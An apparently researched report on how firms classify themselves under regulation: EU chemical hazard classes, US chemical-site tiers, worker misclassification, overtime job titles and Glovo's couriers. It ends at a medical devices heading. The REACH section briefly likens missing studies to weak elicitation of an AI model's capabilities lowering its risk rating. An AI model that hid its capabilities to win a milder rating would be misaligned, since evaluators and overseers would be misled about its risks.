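Under the Classification, Labelling and Packaging (CLP) Regulation, a manufacturer or importer compares the available data on a substance with the criteria for each hazard, such as flammability or toxicity, to decide which hazard classes apply. It then labels the product accordingly and notifies the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). ECHA publishes the notifications in its Classification and Labelling Inventory but does not check their accuracy, as DGUV's *Classification and Labelling Inventory (C&L)*, a guide from Germany's accident insurers, points out.

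The EU decides some classifications itself. Usually a member state makes a proposal, a committee of scientists at ECHA gives an opinion, and the European Commission makes the result binding on every supplier. A substance should normally have such a "harmonised" classification if it causes cancer, damages genes in reproductive cells, or harms fertility or unborn children. These are called CMR substances (carcinogenic, mutagenic or toxic to reproduction). Companies still classify the substance themselves for any hazard the binding classification doesn't cover.

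A stricter class can be expensive because it can trigger more legal duties. Kättström, Beronius and colleagues (2024), in *Fulfilling the criteria for CLP classification*, found 20 EU laws that attach duties to hazard classes. A CMR substance triggers duties under 19 of them, and seven prohibit some use of such substances or exposure to them. A substance that is hazardous only to aquatic life triggers duties under eight. Only four of the laws contain duties that depend on a harmonised classification, such as the ban on CMR substances in cosmetics. In most other cases, the duties apply if the substance meets the classification criteria, and the company is the first to judge whether it does.

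Much of the evidence for that judgement is collected under a second law, REACH. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with ECHA and submit a dossier containing safety data and the classification. Larger volumes require more data. CLP itself does not require companies to test for hazards such as cancer, so a company that leaves out an expensive study may truthfully report that it has no evidence of a hazard, and the substance ends up in a milder class. Weak elicitation of an AI model's capabilities lowers its risk rating in the same way.

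### Do the differences lean towards the milder class?

Companies that supply the same substance often disagree about its hazards. In March 2013, ECHA (2013) reported that about 25% of substances in its inventory had differing classifications. The share must have been higher among substances classified by several companies, because a substance classified by only one cannot show a disagreement. Some differences are legitimate, since one company's product may contain a harmful impurity that another's lacks. Others arise because companies have different data, interpret the same data differently, or fill in the form wrongly. Suppliers must make every effort to agree on one entry, and a 2024 revision of the law added a requirement to explain why an entry differs from the most severe one.

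When companies disagree about how to classify a substance, a harmonised classification gives the official answer. ECHA's *2014 CMR Report* (2015) checked the notifications the agency had received by May 2014 against these classifications, leaving out substances whose binding class depends on conditions such as purity. The notifications in the table include those from REACH registrations, which the last column also shows separately.

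| Hazard | Notifications | Milder than the binding class | After correcting form errors | Registrations milder than the binding class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 122,750 | 5.8% | 3.4% | 2 of 3,964 |
| Genetic damage | 54,130 | 8.8% | 3.0% | 1 of 1,642 |
| Harm to reproduction | 90,543 | 9.9% | 3.7% | 57 of 1,451 |

An honest mistake on the form can easily look like under-classification. Of 1,136 notifiers of nickel diacetate, 1,005 did not enter the correct CMR class, but all of them entered the matching hazard warnings in the labelling section. A company trying to hide the hazard would hardly have included those warnings. Of the 57 milder registrations for harm to reproduction, 48 concerned a single entry for lead compounds. That entry covers a group of substances without listing each one, so a company searching by substance number could miss it.

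An error rate of 3% to 4% is low, but these were the easiest cases, in which a company only had to look up the binding classification. The rate could be much higher for hazards that companies must judge for themselves. ECHA also did not count stricter classifications as errors, because an impurity might justify them. The table therefore cannot show whether companies err more often towards the milder class.

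In a separate part of the analysis, ECHA found 5,675 substances that at least one company had put in a CMR class stricter than any binding one. Companies had registered 1,169 of these under REACH, but no registrant had chosen the stricter class for 462 of them. Those registrants may have had better data showing that the stricter class was unwarranted, or they may have under-classified. ECHA cautioned that when only a minority of notifiers choose a CMR class, they are not necessarily wrong.

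A 2012 update to the list of binding classifications, which applied from December 2013, added or amended 13 CMR entries. For 11 of them, more than 5% of companies' notifications still gave a milder classification than the binding one in May 2014. For tetrahydrofuran, a solvent, 1,250 of 1,531 notifications (82%) were too mild. Yet none of the REACH registrations for the 13 entries was too mild.

This is classification drift in which the category stays the same while the recognised risk grows. Neglect explains most of it better than strategy does. ECHA suspected that some notifiers saw notification as a one-time obligation. An outdated inventory entry also saves a company little if its product label is correct, although ECHA did not compare the two. Registrants often sell larger volumes and so have more to lose from a stricter class, yet they kept their classifications most up to date. But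 ECHA knows more about registrants and can screen their dossiers automatically, so they may have been more afraid of getting caught.

The neglect seems to have continued. *Chemical respiratory sensitization*, a review of chemicals that cause airway allergies, used inventory data from May 2024 and reported that the notified classifications had not been updated since the 2010 deadline. SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026) reports that ECHA still considered late updates to registrations a problem in June 2026.

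ECHA's *Forum pilot project on CMRs and Skin Sensitisers* (2016) describes a trial in which inspectors from five countries asked companies why they had chosen the milder class. ECHA's software had flagged eight registrations whose declared ingredients required a binding class that the company had not applied. The inspectors confirmed a violation in four. One company blamed an accidental error, another a faulty analysis, and a third unclear information about an impurity. The fourth had updated its dossier too early, while it was still changing its production process to remove an impurity.

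In the other four cases the inspectors accepted the company's explanation. Two of these companies, for instance, produced laboratory results showing that the impurity was absent or too dilute to matter. By the end of the project, three of the eight companies had adopted the stricter class, and three had changed their declared composition so that the stricter class no longer applied. Such a change can be an honest correction, but a company could also make it to avoid the stricter class. An inspector needs an analysis of the product itself to tell the difference. The trial cannot be used to estimate an error rate, because ECHA deliberately chose severe and clear-cut suspicions.

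Larger inspections also have not shown whether companies mostly understate or overstate hazards. Most users buy chemicals in mixtures, such as paints and cleaning products, which companies also classify themselves. The Food Packaging Forum, a research foundation, reports that inspections in 2018 found 17% of mixtures wrongly classified, "leading to unidentified risks". But a practitioner's post, *Is industry really classifying and labelling hazardous mixtures incorrectly*, points out that inspectors were not asked in their questionnaire what kind of mistake the company had made. Some of the 17% may have carried warnings that were too strict.

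### How often ECHA checks the safety data

REACH originally required ECHA to check at least 5% of the registration dossiers in each tonnage band. The European Commission (2019) proposed raising this minimum to 20%, the member states agreed unanimously, and the change became law in 2020.

Bergeson & Campbell's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers* (2025) reports that ECHA checked 15,500 registrations between 2009 and 2024, or 23% of all registrations and 34% of those for 100 tonnes or more a year. That implies a total of about 67,000 registrations, of which ECHA covered about 3% in 2024 (almost 2,000) and less than 2% in 2025 (about 1,200). If ECHA chose registrations at random at the 2025 pace, an average registration would wait more than 50 years for a check.

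Checks usually find something missing. According to an ECHA speaker's abstract in BfR's *Data Availability in REACH Registrations*, this was true of 69% of the more than 1,000 dossiers that the agency had checked by the end of 2013. Citeline's *ECHA Report* (2017) reports that 183 new checks in 2016 led to 168 requests for more information, or 92%. Product Safety Letter's *ECHA Faulted 208 for REACH Data in 2025* (2026) reports 208 requests from 214 checks in 2025, or 97%.

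ECHA looks for dossiers that are likely to have gaps, and it may have become better at finding them, so these figures do not mean that almost every dossier is deficient or that companies have become more careless. A request for data also does not overturn a classification, because the missing study might confirm that the milder class was right.

BMUV's *REACH Compliance* presents a first study by Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), which screened 1,932 dossiers for high-volume chemicals and was able to evaluate 1,814. It found that 58% failed to meet the information requirements. Most of these fell short on only one or two endpoints, which are the properties a company must supply data on, such as toxicity to reproduction. Companies had often tested a material that did not match the registered substance, or had not followed the appropriate test guidelines.

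Umweltbundesamt's later study, *REACH Compliance* (2020), covered chemicals registered at 100 to 1,000 tonnes a year and reported results by endpoint rather than by dossier. On average, 24% of the entries were non-compliant, 31% were compliant, and another 31% were too complex for the researchers to reach a conclusion. The non-compliant share ranged from 9% to 46% across endpoints.

The lower average in the later study doesn't mean that smaller registrations are better, because a dossier is deficient if any one of its endpoints is. Even a modest error rate per endpoint can make most dossiers deficient. If a dossier has eight endpoints and each independently has a 10% chance of being deficient, the chance that at least one is deficient is 1 − 0.9^8, or 57%.

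ECHA can demand missing data from a company, but it cannot fine one for a deficient dossier or a wrong hazard class. If the company doesn't comply with the demand, member states decide whether to penalise it. ECHA maintained in 2018 that a large majority of companies complied after such a demand, according to CIRS's *REACH Data on Chemicals Needs to be Improved* (2018). In 2025 it found 70% of the 241 replies it received sufficient and urged member states to act on the rest, Product Safety Letter reports.

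This is a weak deterrent. If a company that gets caught only has to carry out the study it skipped, the fine F is zero and the other loss R equals the saving C. Choosing the lower tier then saves money when C > *p* × *q* × C, which is true whenever detection is less than certain. Even if ECHA checked nine dossiers in ten, a company would on average save money by waiting for ECHA to demand the study. National fines or the loss of a worried customer could reverse this, but the inspectors in the pilot project imposed a penalty for only one of the four violations they confirmed.

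Companies therefore have a motive to leave gaps, but the gaps do not prove that they acted on it. A company that reuses an old study of a similar material saves the cost of a new one, and may sincerely believe that the old one is good enough. Companies that register the same substance normally file jointly and share the cost of the data, but some leave the group and file alone. Their dossiers did no worse than usual in 2025. The consultancy CIRS Group reports that ECHA checked 13 of them that year and found almost all non-compliant. Of all ECHA's checks that year, 97% led to a request for data.

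### Companies that claim a small-business discount

ECHA's fees provide a more direct test of self-interest, because each company declares its own size, and micro, small and medium-sized companies pay much less to register a substance. Unlike assigning a hazard class, declaring a size requires no scientific judgement.

ECHA verifies some of the declarations later. A company that cannot prove its declared size must pay the rest of the fee and an administrative charge, which the consultancy H2 Compliance puts at €2,000 to €20,000. In June 2015, ECHA adjusted the charge to reflect how much a company had gained from the wrong declaration, and lowered it in some cases where the gain was small (ECHA, 2015). A company that corrects its declared size after ECHA first contacts it can have the charge halved.

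These penalties work better than a demand for missing data because a company that gets caught loses more than it saved. Suppose a false declaration saves €10,000 and the charge is €20,000. A company that is caught pays €30,000 in total, the €10,000 it avoided plus the charge, so cheating loses money on average once the chance of detection exceeds one in three. If the company can wait for the first letter and then confess, the charge falls to €10,000 and the chance of detection has to exceed one in two. The lower charge reduces ECHA's work on each case, but it also makes a false declaration less risky.

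Checks have also come late. In one appeal case, ECHA accepted a registration in July 2014 but did not start to verify the company's size until January 2017. In a 2025 regulation on fees, the European Commission said it wanted to replace these retrospective checks because they took a lot of work and often required several exchanges with a company, especially if its status had changed since the declaration. The European Court of Auditors, the European Parliament and the Council had raised concerns about whether companies were paying the correct fees and whether ECHA was carrying out checks quickly enough.

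It is less clear how many of the declarations were wrong, and even a high overturn rate would not prove that companies understated their size on purpose. ECHA has reason to check only companies that claimed a discount, not those that overstated their size and paid too much, so every error it finds will be in the company's favour. The EU's definition of a small company is also easy to misapply, because it counts the staff and turnover of linked businesses. A firm with 20 employees can be "large" if it belongs to a large group.

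ECHA could separate the two explanations by comparing companies that stood to save a lot with companies that stood to save little. Confusion about the definition should be about equally common in both groups if their ownership is similarly complicated. If wrong declarations were much more common among the companies that stood to save more, money would be the more likely explanation.

### Chemical sites in the United States

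The US Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) assigned tiers to sites instead of substances. From 2007, any site that held more than a set amount of one of 322 chemicals had to report it to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). DHS used software to decide from the site's own data whether it was high-risk and, if so, which of four tiers to put it in. High-risk sites had to assess their vulnerabilities and carry out a DHS-approved security plan.

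For toxic chemicals that attackers might release, one important figure was the Distance of Concern, the radius within which a toxic cloud could kill or seriously injure people. Sites calculated this distance with an online tool, and DHS used it to estimate how many people an attack could kill. DHS verified the distance only for sites it had already rated high-risk, so it would not check the figure from a site that avoided that rating by reporting too short a distance.

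*Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2015), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, tested these figures. GAO randomly sampled 475 of the 36,811 sites that had reported since 2007 and found 91 with enough toxic chemicals to have to report a distance. It then recalculated each distance using the site's own data on the chemical, its quantity and the surrounding terrain. One site with more than 200,000 pounds of ammonia had reported 0.9 miles, but the correct figure was at least 2.4. Because area grows with the square of the radius, the true danger zone was about seven times as large as the reported one.

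GAO concluded that at least 44% of such sites had misreported the distance, and that about 43% of these had made it too short. These percentages compare the lower ends of GAO's confidence intervals. Its central estimates give a different picture:

| | Central estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sites with a toxic release threat | 7,749 | 6,409 to 9,092 |
| Sites that misreported the distance | 4,173 | 2,798 to 5,822 |
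| Sites that made it too short | 2,384 | 1,213 to 4,129 |

On these figures, 49 of the 91 sites in the sample (54%) misreported the distance. Of these, 28 (57%) made it too short and the other 21 presumably made it too long. If errors were equally likely in both directions, a split at least this uneven would occur about four times in ten. The sample is therefore no good evidence of a bias towards the lower tier, though a modest bias could easily go undetected with only 49 errors.

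Even a clear bias would have had an innocent explanation. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required many of the same sites to use the same tool to plan for accidents, and EPA rules let them count dikes and enclosures that would contain a leak. DHS did not allow this, because an attacker would release the chemical deliberately. A site that gave DHS its EPA figure would have understated the distance without intending to mislead.

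Most of the errors also had no effect on the tier. DHS reran its software with corrected distances and found only one site in the sample that it might have put in the wrong category. GAO could not verify this result, but calculated that it would correspond to about 85 sites nationwide, with a range from 2 to 543. So a site would usually have gained nothing by shortening its distance, which suggests that the errors were honest mistakes. But sites may not have known which distances would change their tier, and some could have shortened theirs in the hope that it would help.

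A site could avoid the programme entirely by not reporting. In 2013 DHS compared its records with the EPA's and contacted about 3,300 sites that seemed to be missing. Of these, 1,056 should have reported. By April 2015 DHS had rated 24 of them high-risk, with 44 still undecided. Even if all 44 were high-risk, the share would be 6.4%, compared with about 8% for all the sites that had reported. If dangerous sites had been hiding, their share should have been higher among the missing ones. However, the comparison could find only sites the EPA knew about, and a site that wanted to hide might have avoided both agencies.

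DHS could fine a site up to $25,000 a day or order it to stop operating, but only after the site had disobeyed an earlier order. Of the 69 high-risk sites with completed inspection reports by February 2015, 34 had missed deadlines for security measures they had promised. DHS chose to work with these sites instead of taking enforcement action.

After GAO's report, DHS stopped asking sites to calculate the distance. From October 2016, sites reported the properties of their chemicals and DHS did the calculation. DHS also identified the 158 sites that could cause the greatest harm and asked them for new data. GAO reports that by May 2017, 156 had replied and DHS had finished its quality review of 145 replies. The new method prevented sites from miscalculating the distance, but a site could still understate how much of a chemical it held. To catch that, DHS had to question unlikely figures or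 inspect the site.

In July 2023 Congress let the programme's legal authority expire, so DHS could no longer require sites to report their chemicals or admit inspectors. A site that began to store more of a dangerous chemical no longer had to tell the department, so its tier on file could become outdated.

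## Labour: employers that classify their own workers

Honest mistakes could explain most of the wrong classifications in the chemical records. Employers' classifications under American labour law give clearer evidence of intent, because the savings from putting a worker in a cheaper category are easy to calculate and one of the thresholds is based on salary, which companies state in job advertisements.

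### What each label saves

An employer decides whether to classify each worker as an employee or as an independent contractor, someone who runs their own business. *Tax Gap*, a 2011 Congressional Research Service report, explains that a company must withhold income tax from an employee's wages, withhold and pay Social Security and Medicare tax, and pay unemployment tax. It has none of these obligations when it pays a contractor. The employer's own share of Social Security and Medicare tax is 7.65% of most wages, so classifying a worker paid $50,000 a year as a contractor saves the employer $3,825 a year in that tax alone.

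Contractors also have no right to a minimum wage, overtime pay or unemployment benefits. But *Independent Contractors* (de Silva, Millett and colleagues, 2000), a study by the consulting firm Planmatics for the US Department of Labor, named workers' compensation, the insurance that covers injuries at work, as the leading motive for using contractors. Companies that use them avoid both the premiums and the disputes over injuries.

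The company also decides whether overtime rules apply to each employee. The Fair Labor Standards Act (FLSA) requires one and a half times the normal rate for hours beyond 40 a week, but exempts employees who receive a fixed salary of at least a set level and whose main work is executive, administrative or professional. To qualify for the executive exemption, an employee must manage a business or department, supervise at least two people and have a say in hiring and firing.

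The salary level was $455 a week from 2004 and rose to $684 in 2020. Anyone can check a salary against it, but only people inside the company can easily tell what an employee does. A job title does not determine overtime eligibility, as Mondaq's *Exaggerating Job Titles Won’t Magically Transform Employees’ Overtime Eligibility* points out, but it is often the only evidence of duties that an outsider sees.

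### How many employers misclassify workers

The best national estimate of misclassification is more than 40 years old. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, examined the 1984 employment tax returns of about 3,300 randomly chosen employers. The Congressional Research Service reports that 15% of employers had misclassified a total of 3.4 million employees as contractors, at a cost of $1.6 billion in tax, or about $470 per worker. A later analysis that de Silva and colleagues cite gives slightly lower figures for the same study, 13% of employers and 3.3 million workers.

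That analysis also found that the misclassified workers made up only about 2% of the workforce of the employers examined. The 15% figure is higher because it includes any employer with at least one misclassified worker, just as one deficient endpoint makes a whole chemical dossier deficient. Companies with fewer than 100 workers employed about 40% of the workforce but accounted for nearly 90% of the misclassified workers.

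De Silva and colleagues instead used state audits that check whether employers have paid their unemployment insurance tax. Nine states supplied usable data, mostly for 1998. Some figures are partly estimates, especially the tax figures for Nebraska and New Jersey.

| State | Audits chosen at random | Audited employers with misclassified workers | Unemployment tax under-reported as a result |
|---|---|---|---|
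| Maryland | 100% | 20% | 2.0% |
| Colorado | 90% | 34% | 3.6% |
| California | Random audits only | 29% | 7.5% |
| Minnesota | 30% to 50% | 13% | 0.3% |
| Washington | 30% to 50% | 10% | 0.4% |
| Nebraska | 30% to 50% | 10% | 8.3% |
| New Jersey | 30% | 9% | 9.9% |
| Wisconsin | 18% | 23% | 0.3% |
| Connecticut | Not given | 42% | 2.5% |

The study's summary gives a range of roughly 10% to 30% of employers, which later reports have repeated, but the state figures run from 9% to 42%. Wisconsin is another case where the share of employers that misclassify workers is a poor measure of the scale of the problem. Almost a quarter of those audited had misclassified someone, yet the state lost less than 1% of its unemployment tax.

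Another widely repeated number is that misclassification of 1% of workers costs the unemployment insurance funds $198 million a year. De Silva and colleagues assumed the 1% rather than measuring it. They also calculated that the funds would save about $203 million in unpaid benefits to these workers, so the funds would roughly break even. The workers bore the loss, with an estimated 80,000 a year missing out on benefits they were entitled to.

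No more recent study has replaced these two. GAO concluded in 2009 that the national extent of misclassification was unknown. In 2017 it reviewed unfinished results from newer IRS audits. Worker classification was among the items that employers misreported most often, and it led to some of the largest corrections to taxable wages. The IRS had no formal plan to complete the analysis. Insurance Journal's *Misclassification Costs Workers, Social Insurance* (2026) reports that the National Employment Law Project, a worker advocacy group, has done a new analysis of state studies. The analysis puts the share of employers that misclassify workers at 10% to 30%, the same range as in 2000. Because it draws on existing state reports, the match is poor evidence that the rate has stayed constant.

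### How often anyone checks

When de Silva and colleagues wrote, the Labor Department required each state to audit at least 2% of its employers a year. States generally audited fewer, according to the National Employment Law Project (2015). Even at 2%, an employer picked at random would wait an average of 50 years for an audit.

Auditors find misclassification more often when they choose employers that already look suspicious because of a tip, high staff turnover or an earlier violation. Suppose that 150 of a state's 1,000 employers misclassify workers, and that auditors receive tips about 100 employers, 65 of which do so. Audits of those 100 would find misclassification at 65% of them, while random audits would find it at 15%. Only the 15% figure describes employers in general. The same effect appears in California, where random audits found misclassified workers at 29% of employers. The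 share rose to 65% when de Silva and colleagues added the targeted audits.

Comparisons between states are less clear. Maryland and Colorado, which chose all or nearly all of their audits at random, found more misclassification than four states that chose at most half of theirs at random. Targeting alone would have produced the opposite pattern, so differences in state law, local industries or record-keeping must have mattered more. Colorado officials also said that states may drop the employers with the lowest tax rates from supposedly random samples because they expect to find less there.

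When a company files accurate tax forms about its payments to contractors, the authority can use those forms to target it and find its mistakes. GAO's 1989 report *Tax Administration* describes a test in which IRS officers interviewed 408 employers, randomly sampled from a pool of 32,000, and suspected misclassification at 157 (38%). GAO reports that by March 1989 the officers had fully examined 96 of these employers and confirmed misclassification at 92.

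State officials disagreed about whether to target audits at likely violations. Those who preferred random selection wanted every employer to face some chance of an audit, and saw audits partly as a way to teach employers the rules. Supporters of targeting cited the revenue from audits. In 12 states that the Labor Department's inspector general reviewed, the return on an hour of auditing ranged from a net loss of $8 to a gain of $241. The department encouraged states to choose at least 10% of audits at random and to target the rest at likely violations.

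Even perfect audits would deter little misclassification at these rates. If an employer has a 2% chance of being audited each year, and an audit always uncovers misclassification and recovers three years of savings, the employer can expect to repay only 6% of what it saves. The state would have to collect almost 17 times as much from each employer it caught to make misclassification unprofitable.

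Misclassification is more likely to be detected when a worker has a reason to complain. If a company dismisses a supposed contractor who then applies for unemployment benefits, the state has to decide whether that person was an employee. When employers claimed to have used a contractor, officials sided with the worker in more than 86% of cases in Minnesota and in 90% to 95% in Colorado and Florida. These rates are much higher than any from random audits, but they cover only workers who lost their jobs, applied for benefits and had their claims disputed, so they leave out workers who were content to be classified as contractors.

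Some workers benefit financially from being misclassified. In the 1984 study, employers had reported the pay of 84% of the misclassified workers to the IRS, and those workers declared 77% of it on their tax returns. When employers had not reported the pay, workers declared only 29%. A worker who pays less tax as a contractor is unlikely to report the employer, so complaints will miss arrangements that benefit both sides.

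### Honest error and willing contractors

Employers' groups argue that many supposed violations are honest mistakes under vague law, and recent history supports them. The Labor Department adopted one test for contractor status in January 2021 and replaced it with a six-factor test in March 2024. The department's *Small Entity Compliance Guide* said the new test would reduce misclassification and give businesses more certainty. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, says it did the opposite and left employers unsure whether they had classified their workers properly. Foley & Lardner's *Reclassifying Employees to Independent Contractors Just Became Easier* (2026) counts three changes to the test in five years.

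The U.S. Department of Labor (2026) announced another change on 19 November, which takes effect on 22 January 2027. The basic question will be whether workers are in business for themselves or depend economically on the employer. Two "core" factors carry the most weight:

- how much control the employer has over the work;
- whether the worker can make a profit or loss through initiative or investment.

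Skill, the permanence of the relationship and whether the work is an integrated part of production can also count. Actual practice matters more than what a contract permits. The department added 14 worked examples, some about truck drivers and digital platform workers.

The new rule covers only certain federal labour laws, mainly on wages and family leave. Federal tax law and the states keep their own tests, including the strict "ABC" test used in California and some other states, so the same driver could be a contractor under one law and an employee under another. If a company relabels drivers after January because the new federal test allows it, that will not be under-classification for wage purposes, even though the drivers' work will not have changed.

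De Silva and colleagues describe a New Jersey dispute in which the two sides interpreted the same facts differently. The state demanded about $595,000 in taxes from Houston Dry Wall, which brought construction workers from Texas and called them contractors. The company's lawyer argued that the workers had their own trades, owned vans and worked for other people. State officials replied that the company bought the materials and decided when and where the men worked. A small employer without a lawyer could easily misjudge such a case.

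In a 1997 federal survey, nearly 84% of contractors preferred their arrangement to a traditional job, compared with about a third of temporary agency workers. The contractors also earned 15% more on average than people in traditional work. However, the survey counted people who described themselves as contractors, and de Silva and colleagues thought that misclassified workers had probably described themselves as employees. Although the survey is good evidence that real contractors like their status, it is therefore poor evidence about workers whom employers had mislabelled. A worker's preference also doesn't change their legal status, which depends on how the work is done.

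The audits cannot measure how much of the error is honest. Auditors look for unpaid tax, so they would rarely record a contractor whom a company had cautiously treated as an employee. De Silva and colleagues cite a 1990 study of Illinois employers by Burgess, who concluded that accidents could not explain the under-reporting because it varied systematically with a company's size, industry and tax rate. The link with size is ambiguous, since small companies often know less about the law. The link with the tax rate is better evidence of a motive, but companies that dismiss many people also pay higher rates, and they may have more workers whose status is doubtful.

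### Managers just above the overtime line

The overtime exemption allows a better test. In *Too Many Managers*, Cohen, Gurun and Ozel (2023) examined whether companies give employees managerial titles when doing so can save money. Employees who earn less than $455 a week get overtime whatever their title, but those who earn at least that much can be exempt. A company that wants to avoid overtime therefore has a reason to offer a salary of at least $455 and call the job managerial. Real managerial work should become more common gradually as pay rises, without a jump at $455.

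Cohen and colleagues used a database of online job advertisements from 2010 to 2018. They kept 450,025 full-time jobs at private companies that paid within $50 of the threshold, and left out five states that set their own salary levels. A title counted as managerial if it contained one of seven words, such as "manager", "supervisor" or "coordinator".

Salaried positions with a managerial title made up 1.4% of jobs paying $430 to $455 a week and 6.9% of jobs paying $455 to $480. The paper reports this as a 485% increase, but 6.9% is about 4.9 times 1.4%, an increase of roughly 390%. Part of the increase comes from differences between the companies that advertise at each salary. The researchers got a more reliable estimate by comparing jobs at the same company and adjusting for pay, year, and required education and experience. In that comparison, the share rose by 1.5 percentage points from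 a base of 1.9%, an increase of about 80%.

They then repeated the comparison in places where a managerial title should bring no such saving:

| Jobs compared | Change in the share above the line |
|---|---|
| Salaried managers at $455, states that use the federal level | +1.5 points |
| Salaried managers at $455, states with their own levels | +0.4 points, not significant |
| Salaried managers at $405 | +0.1 points, not significant |
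| Salaried managers at $505 | −1.9 points |
| Hourly or daily paid managers at $455 | −2.4 points |

The row for hourly workers is especially informative because companies must pay them overtime whatever their title. Managerial titles became less common among these workers above $455. If companies had a general tendency to call better-paid staff managers, the titles would have become more common among hourly workers too. The comparison between states is weaker than it looks, because the difference between 1.5 and 0.4 points is only borderline statistically significant.

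A jump at the threshold could still have a lawful explanation. A shop that pays a real assistant manager $440 may raise the salary to $455 to qualify for the exemption. The raise costs $15 a week and saves about $60 in a week when the manager works 3.6 hours of overtime. Advertisements show titles and salaries but not duties, so the researchers needed other evidence that some of the titles were false.

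They picked out by hand 256 titles that sounded fake, from 830 advertisements, including "carpet shampoo manager", "price scanning coordinator" and "director of first impressions" (a receptionist). Salaried jobs with such titles were 139% more common just above the threshold than just below it. The sample is small and the choice of titles subjective, but the result points in the same direction as the main one.

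If a company had advertised at least one salaried managerial job just above the threshold in a given state and year, inspectors were 84% more likely than average to find an FLSA violation there, and 130% more likely to find a wilful or repeated one. Large employers post more jobs and probably attract more complaints, which may explain part of this. The researchers suggest that the Labor Department could use job advertisements as a cheap way to choose which companies to inspect. About 65% of its FLSA cases between 2012 and 2019 began with a complaint.

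Classifications also changed with incentives, as we would expect if companies choose them strategically. During the period, five states passed "right-to-work" laws, which weaken unions. Companies that operated both in one of these states and elsewhere began to advertise more of the suspicious jobs in that state than in their other locations. Such jobs became rarer where new shale gas wells had brought money into local banks and made credit easier to get. Confusion about the law would not obviously explain either change.

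For an employee paid exactly $455 a week, 3.6 unpaid overtime hours a week come to $3,194 a year, or 13.5% of salary. Cohen and colleagues estimate that companies avoid about $4 billion a year in overtime pay through strategic job titles. They assumed that 2.65 million salaried managers earning less than $50,000 each worked 3.6 hours of overtime a week, and that about 31% of their titles were strategic. The 31% comes from jobs paying near $455 a week ($23,660 a year), but they applied it to people earning up to about twice as much. The total could therefore be far too high, but this does not affect the evidence of a jump at the $455 threshold.

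They compare the $4 billion with the $226 million in back wages that the Labor Department secured for FLSA violations in 2019, and conclude that the benefit is about 18 times the cost. This comparison leaves out private lawsuits, which can be expensive. A court awarded 1,424 store managers at Family Dollar, a discount chain, $35 million in unpaid overtime, or almost $25,000 each. The managers had worked 60 to 90 hours a week, mostly stocking shelves, running tills and unloading trucks, and said they spent only five to 10 hours managing.

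The researchers also checked whether a better title helps an employee's career, as employers might argue, and found no long-term benefit in wages or promotion. Their study is much stronger evidence of intent than the audits, because it shows that employers use a label more often at the exact salary where it starts to save money, and not more often where it saves nothing. It does not identify which employers broke the law, and it covers overtime rather than contractor status.

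### What a wrong label costs

Section 3509 of the US tax code reduces what an employer owes for unintentionally misclassifying a worker. An employer that reported the payments to the IRS owes its own 7.65% share of Social Security and Medicare tax, a fifth of the worker's equal share, and 1.5% of pay in place of the income tax it failed to withhold. For a worker paid $50,000, that comes to $5,340, or $6,855 if the employer did not report the payments. An employer that intentionally disregarded the rules does not qualify for the reduced rates.

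These amounts do not deter much. The employer saved $3,825 on its own share of the tax, so having to pay $5,340 makes misclassification unprofitable only if the chance of detection is above 72%. Interest, other penalties and state taxes add to the bill, but the employer has also saved on insurance and benefits. Under a voluntary IRS settlement programme, an employer that comes forward before an audit and agrees to treat the workers as employees in future pays only a tenth of the reduced amount for one year, or $534. This makes misclassification less risky, as does ECHA's halved charge for companies that correct their declared size.

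In the test that GAO described in 1989, the officers recommended $16.7 million in taxes and penalties for 17,347 workers over two years, or about $480 per worker a year. The employer's share of Social Security and Medicare tax was then 7.15%, so an employer would have owed that much in these taxes alone on a salary of only $6,700. Many of the workers may have had part-time or short jobs, but the amount still looks too small to be much of a punishment.

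Section 530 of the Revenue Act of 1978 exempts some employers from paying employment taxes on workers they misclassified as contractors. Congress passed it after businesses protested against large tax bills for workers they had treated as contractors. An employer qualifies if it has treated similar workers consistently, filed the required forms and had a reasonable basis for its decision. That basis can be a court ruling, an earlier IRS audit or a long-standing practice in a significant part of its industry. The IRS cannot make a qualifying employer reclassify the workers for tax purposes, even if they are plainly employees. Section 530 also bars the IRS from issuing general rules on who is an employee for these taxes.

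The protection is fair to a company that relied on official advice, but the part about industry practice rewards competitors that all make the same error. Once enough of them use the cheaper label, each can cite the others as its reasonable basis, and the IRS cannot easily correct the classification. GAO described the section as an obstacle to using tax forms against misclassification, because the IRS did not always have the power to act when it found a wrongly labelled worker.

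Section 530 applies only to federal employment taxes. Workers can still sue under the FLSA for unpaid overtime, usually going back two years, or three if the violation was wilful. They often receive the same amount again in damages. Claims for benefits can cost more than the taxes. In the early 1990s, the IRS found that Microsoft had misclassified a few hundred workers, who had worked in its offices under its managers for years. Many of them then sued for regular employees' benefits, including the right to buy company shares at a discount, and won.

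### Glovo

Large fines do not always change a company's behaviour quickly. The Barcelona delivery company Glovo treated most of its couriers in Spain as self-employed. In September 2020, Spain's Supreme Court ruled that one of them was an employee. In August 2021, a new law took effect that presumed couriers for delivery apps to be employees. The EU's Platform Work Directive now requires every member state to have a presumption of this kind for platform work. After the Spanish law took effect, Glovo hired some couriers but kept most of them self-employed. It changed its app to give them more freedom over when they worked, and argued that this made the self-employed label correct.

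Labour inspectors disagreed, and the Spanish government announced fines of €79 million in September 2022 and €57 million in January 2023. Glovo contested the fines and kept its classification for almost two more years. In December 2024 its German owner, Delivery Hero, announced that Glovo would employ its couriers in Spain, and expected the change to reduce Glovo's operating profit by about €100 million in 2025.

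At the estimated €100 million a year, the old model would have saved Glovo about €330 million over the 40 months between August 2021 and December 2024, compared with €136 million for the two fines. The saving was probably smaller in the earlier years, but Glovo could have paid both fines in full and still saved money.

By the end of 2024, keeping couriers self-employed had become riskier. Delivery Hero put its possible liability for fines and unpaid social security contributions at €440 million to €770 million, and the total grew while the couriers stayed self-employed. Spain had also amended its criminal code in late 2022 so that managers who kept workers in false self-employment after an official penalty could go to prison. Glovo's co-founder and chief executive, Oscar Pierre, was due to appear before a judge in Barcelona the day after the announcement.

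Delivery Hero said it wanted to avoid further legal uncertainty, which could mean the liabilities, the criminal case or both. The timing suggests that the criminal case mattered, since the company had already faced the fines for two years. But by then the liabilities had grown large enough to justify the change on financial grounds alone, so Glovo's decision does not show whether the threat of prison would have worked on its own.

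## Medical devices: manufacturers that classify their own products

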